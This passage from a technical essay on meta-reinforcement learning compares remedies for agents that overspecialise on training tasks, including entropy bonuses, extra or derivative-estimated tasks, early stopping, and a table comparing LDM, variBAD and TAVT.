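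Practical agents often include an entropy bonus, a small reward for acting randomly, which has a similar effect. LDM's Half-cheetah agent had a bonus weighted at 0.01, but its test return still decayed. The variBAD agents on the semicircle had the same bonus and still failed to generalise from 10 goals. Neither paper reports results with a stronger bonus, so these experiments show only that a weak one isn't enough.

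### Adding training tasks

Adding training tasks has the best-supported effect on the generalisation gap, based on experiments on the semicircle and in visual games. But those experiments measured the size of the gap, not when test return fell. The prediction that more tasks delay specialisation comes from the crossover formula for sequence models.

In the gridworld, the 18 training goals already fill both bands, so any new goals must come from the middle cells, as they did for the oracles. Within the same 100 million steps, adding them reduces the number of trials per goal from about 46,000 to about 18,000. The agent also has to search a wider area, which lowers its first-episode return on the original 18 goals. An agent that will only face those 18 goals would therefore do better without the extra ones.

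Building new tasks can be expensive, especially with real robots. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, calculate what would have happened in a slightly different task instead. In their work "context" means a known property of the task, such as a robot's weight, and not the agent's memory of a trial. For each recorded step, they estimate the outcome after a small change Δc in that property:

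new next state = s′ + (∂s′/∂c) × Δc

new reward = r + (∂r/∂c) × Δc + (∂r/∂s′) × (∂s′/∂c) × Δc.

Suppose a force of 1 pushes a cart of mass 1 from rest for one second, bringing its speed to 1. For a cart of mass 1.1, the method estimates a speed of 0.9, while the true speed is 0.909. For a mass of 1.2, it estimates 0.8, while the true speed is 0.833. Doubling the change in mass almost quadruples the error. Chapman and colleagues prove a similar rule for the estimated long-term value of an action. If the task changes smoothly enough and the discount factor isn't too high, the error grows at most with the square of Δc. They also report better generalisation in simulated environments.

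The method assumes that the agent can observe the property that changes and that the designer knows the derivatives. A meta-RL agent has to infer the task, so the method cannot directly replace meta-training. It could supply extra training tasks when the physics varies smoothly, but it would not help in the gridworld, where moving the goal changes the reward abruptly and the derivatives are zero or undefined.

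### Stopping at the right time

If test return peaks early, the designer can try to save the agent at its peak by regularly measuring return on validation tasks and keeping the checkpoint with the highest score.

In the gridworld this would take very little computation. Running four 30-step episodes on each of 9 validation goals takes 1,080 steps, so doing it at 100 checkpoints adds about 0.1% to a training run of 100 million steps. The larger drawback is that the validation tasks can't be used for training, which matters most when tasks are scarce.

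The choice of validation tasks can determine whether early stopping works at all. Here is an invented run in which the agent gradually specialises in the two bands of training goals:

| Training steps | Return on training goals | Return on held-out goals in the bands | Return on goals in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 18 | 16 | 15 |
| 50 million | 22 | 20 | 12 |
| 100 million | 23 | 21 | 5 |

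If the validation goals came from the bands, the designer would keep the last checkpoint and not notice that return in the middle had fallen by 10 points. If they came from the middle, the designer would keep the first checkpoint and lose 5 points on the training goals and on new goals like them. If future goals are equally likely to come from the bands or the middle, the second checkpoint is the best of the three, with an average return of 16. Early stopping therefore lets the designer choose a compromise between specialising and generalising but can't remove the conflict, and the best compromise depends on which goals the agent will face.

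Lee and Chung's experiment with β shows the same problem in measured returns. A designer who validated only on goals between the training goals would choose a small β, and the agent would do worse on goals outside the training range.

The ablations of LDM and TAVT compare settings such as β on the test tasks, and neither paper describes a separate validation set. A designer without access to the test tasks may not find equally good settings, so the published scores could be somewhat optimistic.

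### Comparing the remedies

Comparisons should report at least return on the training tasks, peak test return, final test return, and the resources each method uses, because a method can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

| Remedy | Training return | Peak test return | Final test return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | Equal to RL² in the gridworld, higher in robot control | Ahead of RL² early on Half-cheetah; no figure given | Higher than RL² in its own tests, despite decay on Half-cheetah | About a quarter more running time than RL² |
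| Smoothing, with variBAD | Not reported | No figure given | Modestly higher with 20 or 30 goals | A quarter or more of the workers run dream tasks |
| TAVT | No separate figure for the robot arm | No figure given | 92% to 99% success on disjoint robot-arm tests | More memory, longer training and more settings |
| Penalty on the policy | Lower if the penalty is strong | Not measured | Guaranteed only with very many tasks | Little extra computation |
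| More training tasks | Can fall in the first episode | Not compared | Higher if the new tasks are relevant | New tasks to build, and less practice on each |
| Early stopping | Lower if it was still rising | Kept if validation tasks resemble test tasks | Same as at the chosen checkpoint | Few extra steps, but some tasks are unavailable for training |

The unreported peaks matter because an agent whose test return has decayed is a weak baseline. Suppose RL² peaks at a test return of 15 and ends at 8, while a new method ends at 16. The new method seems to gain 8 points, but stopping RL² at its peak would have gained 7 of them with almost no extra effort. LDM's gridworld result may be inflated in this way, since Lee and Chung don't report RL²'s peak.

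Matching the computing time isn't enough to make the comparison fair. Giving RL² the six extra hours that LDM needed on Half-cheetah could lower its test return further if it was already specialising in its training tasks. A stricter comparison would give each agent the same computing budget, select its best checkpoint on the same validation tasks, and only then run the test tasks.
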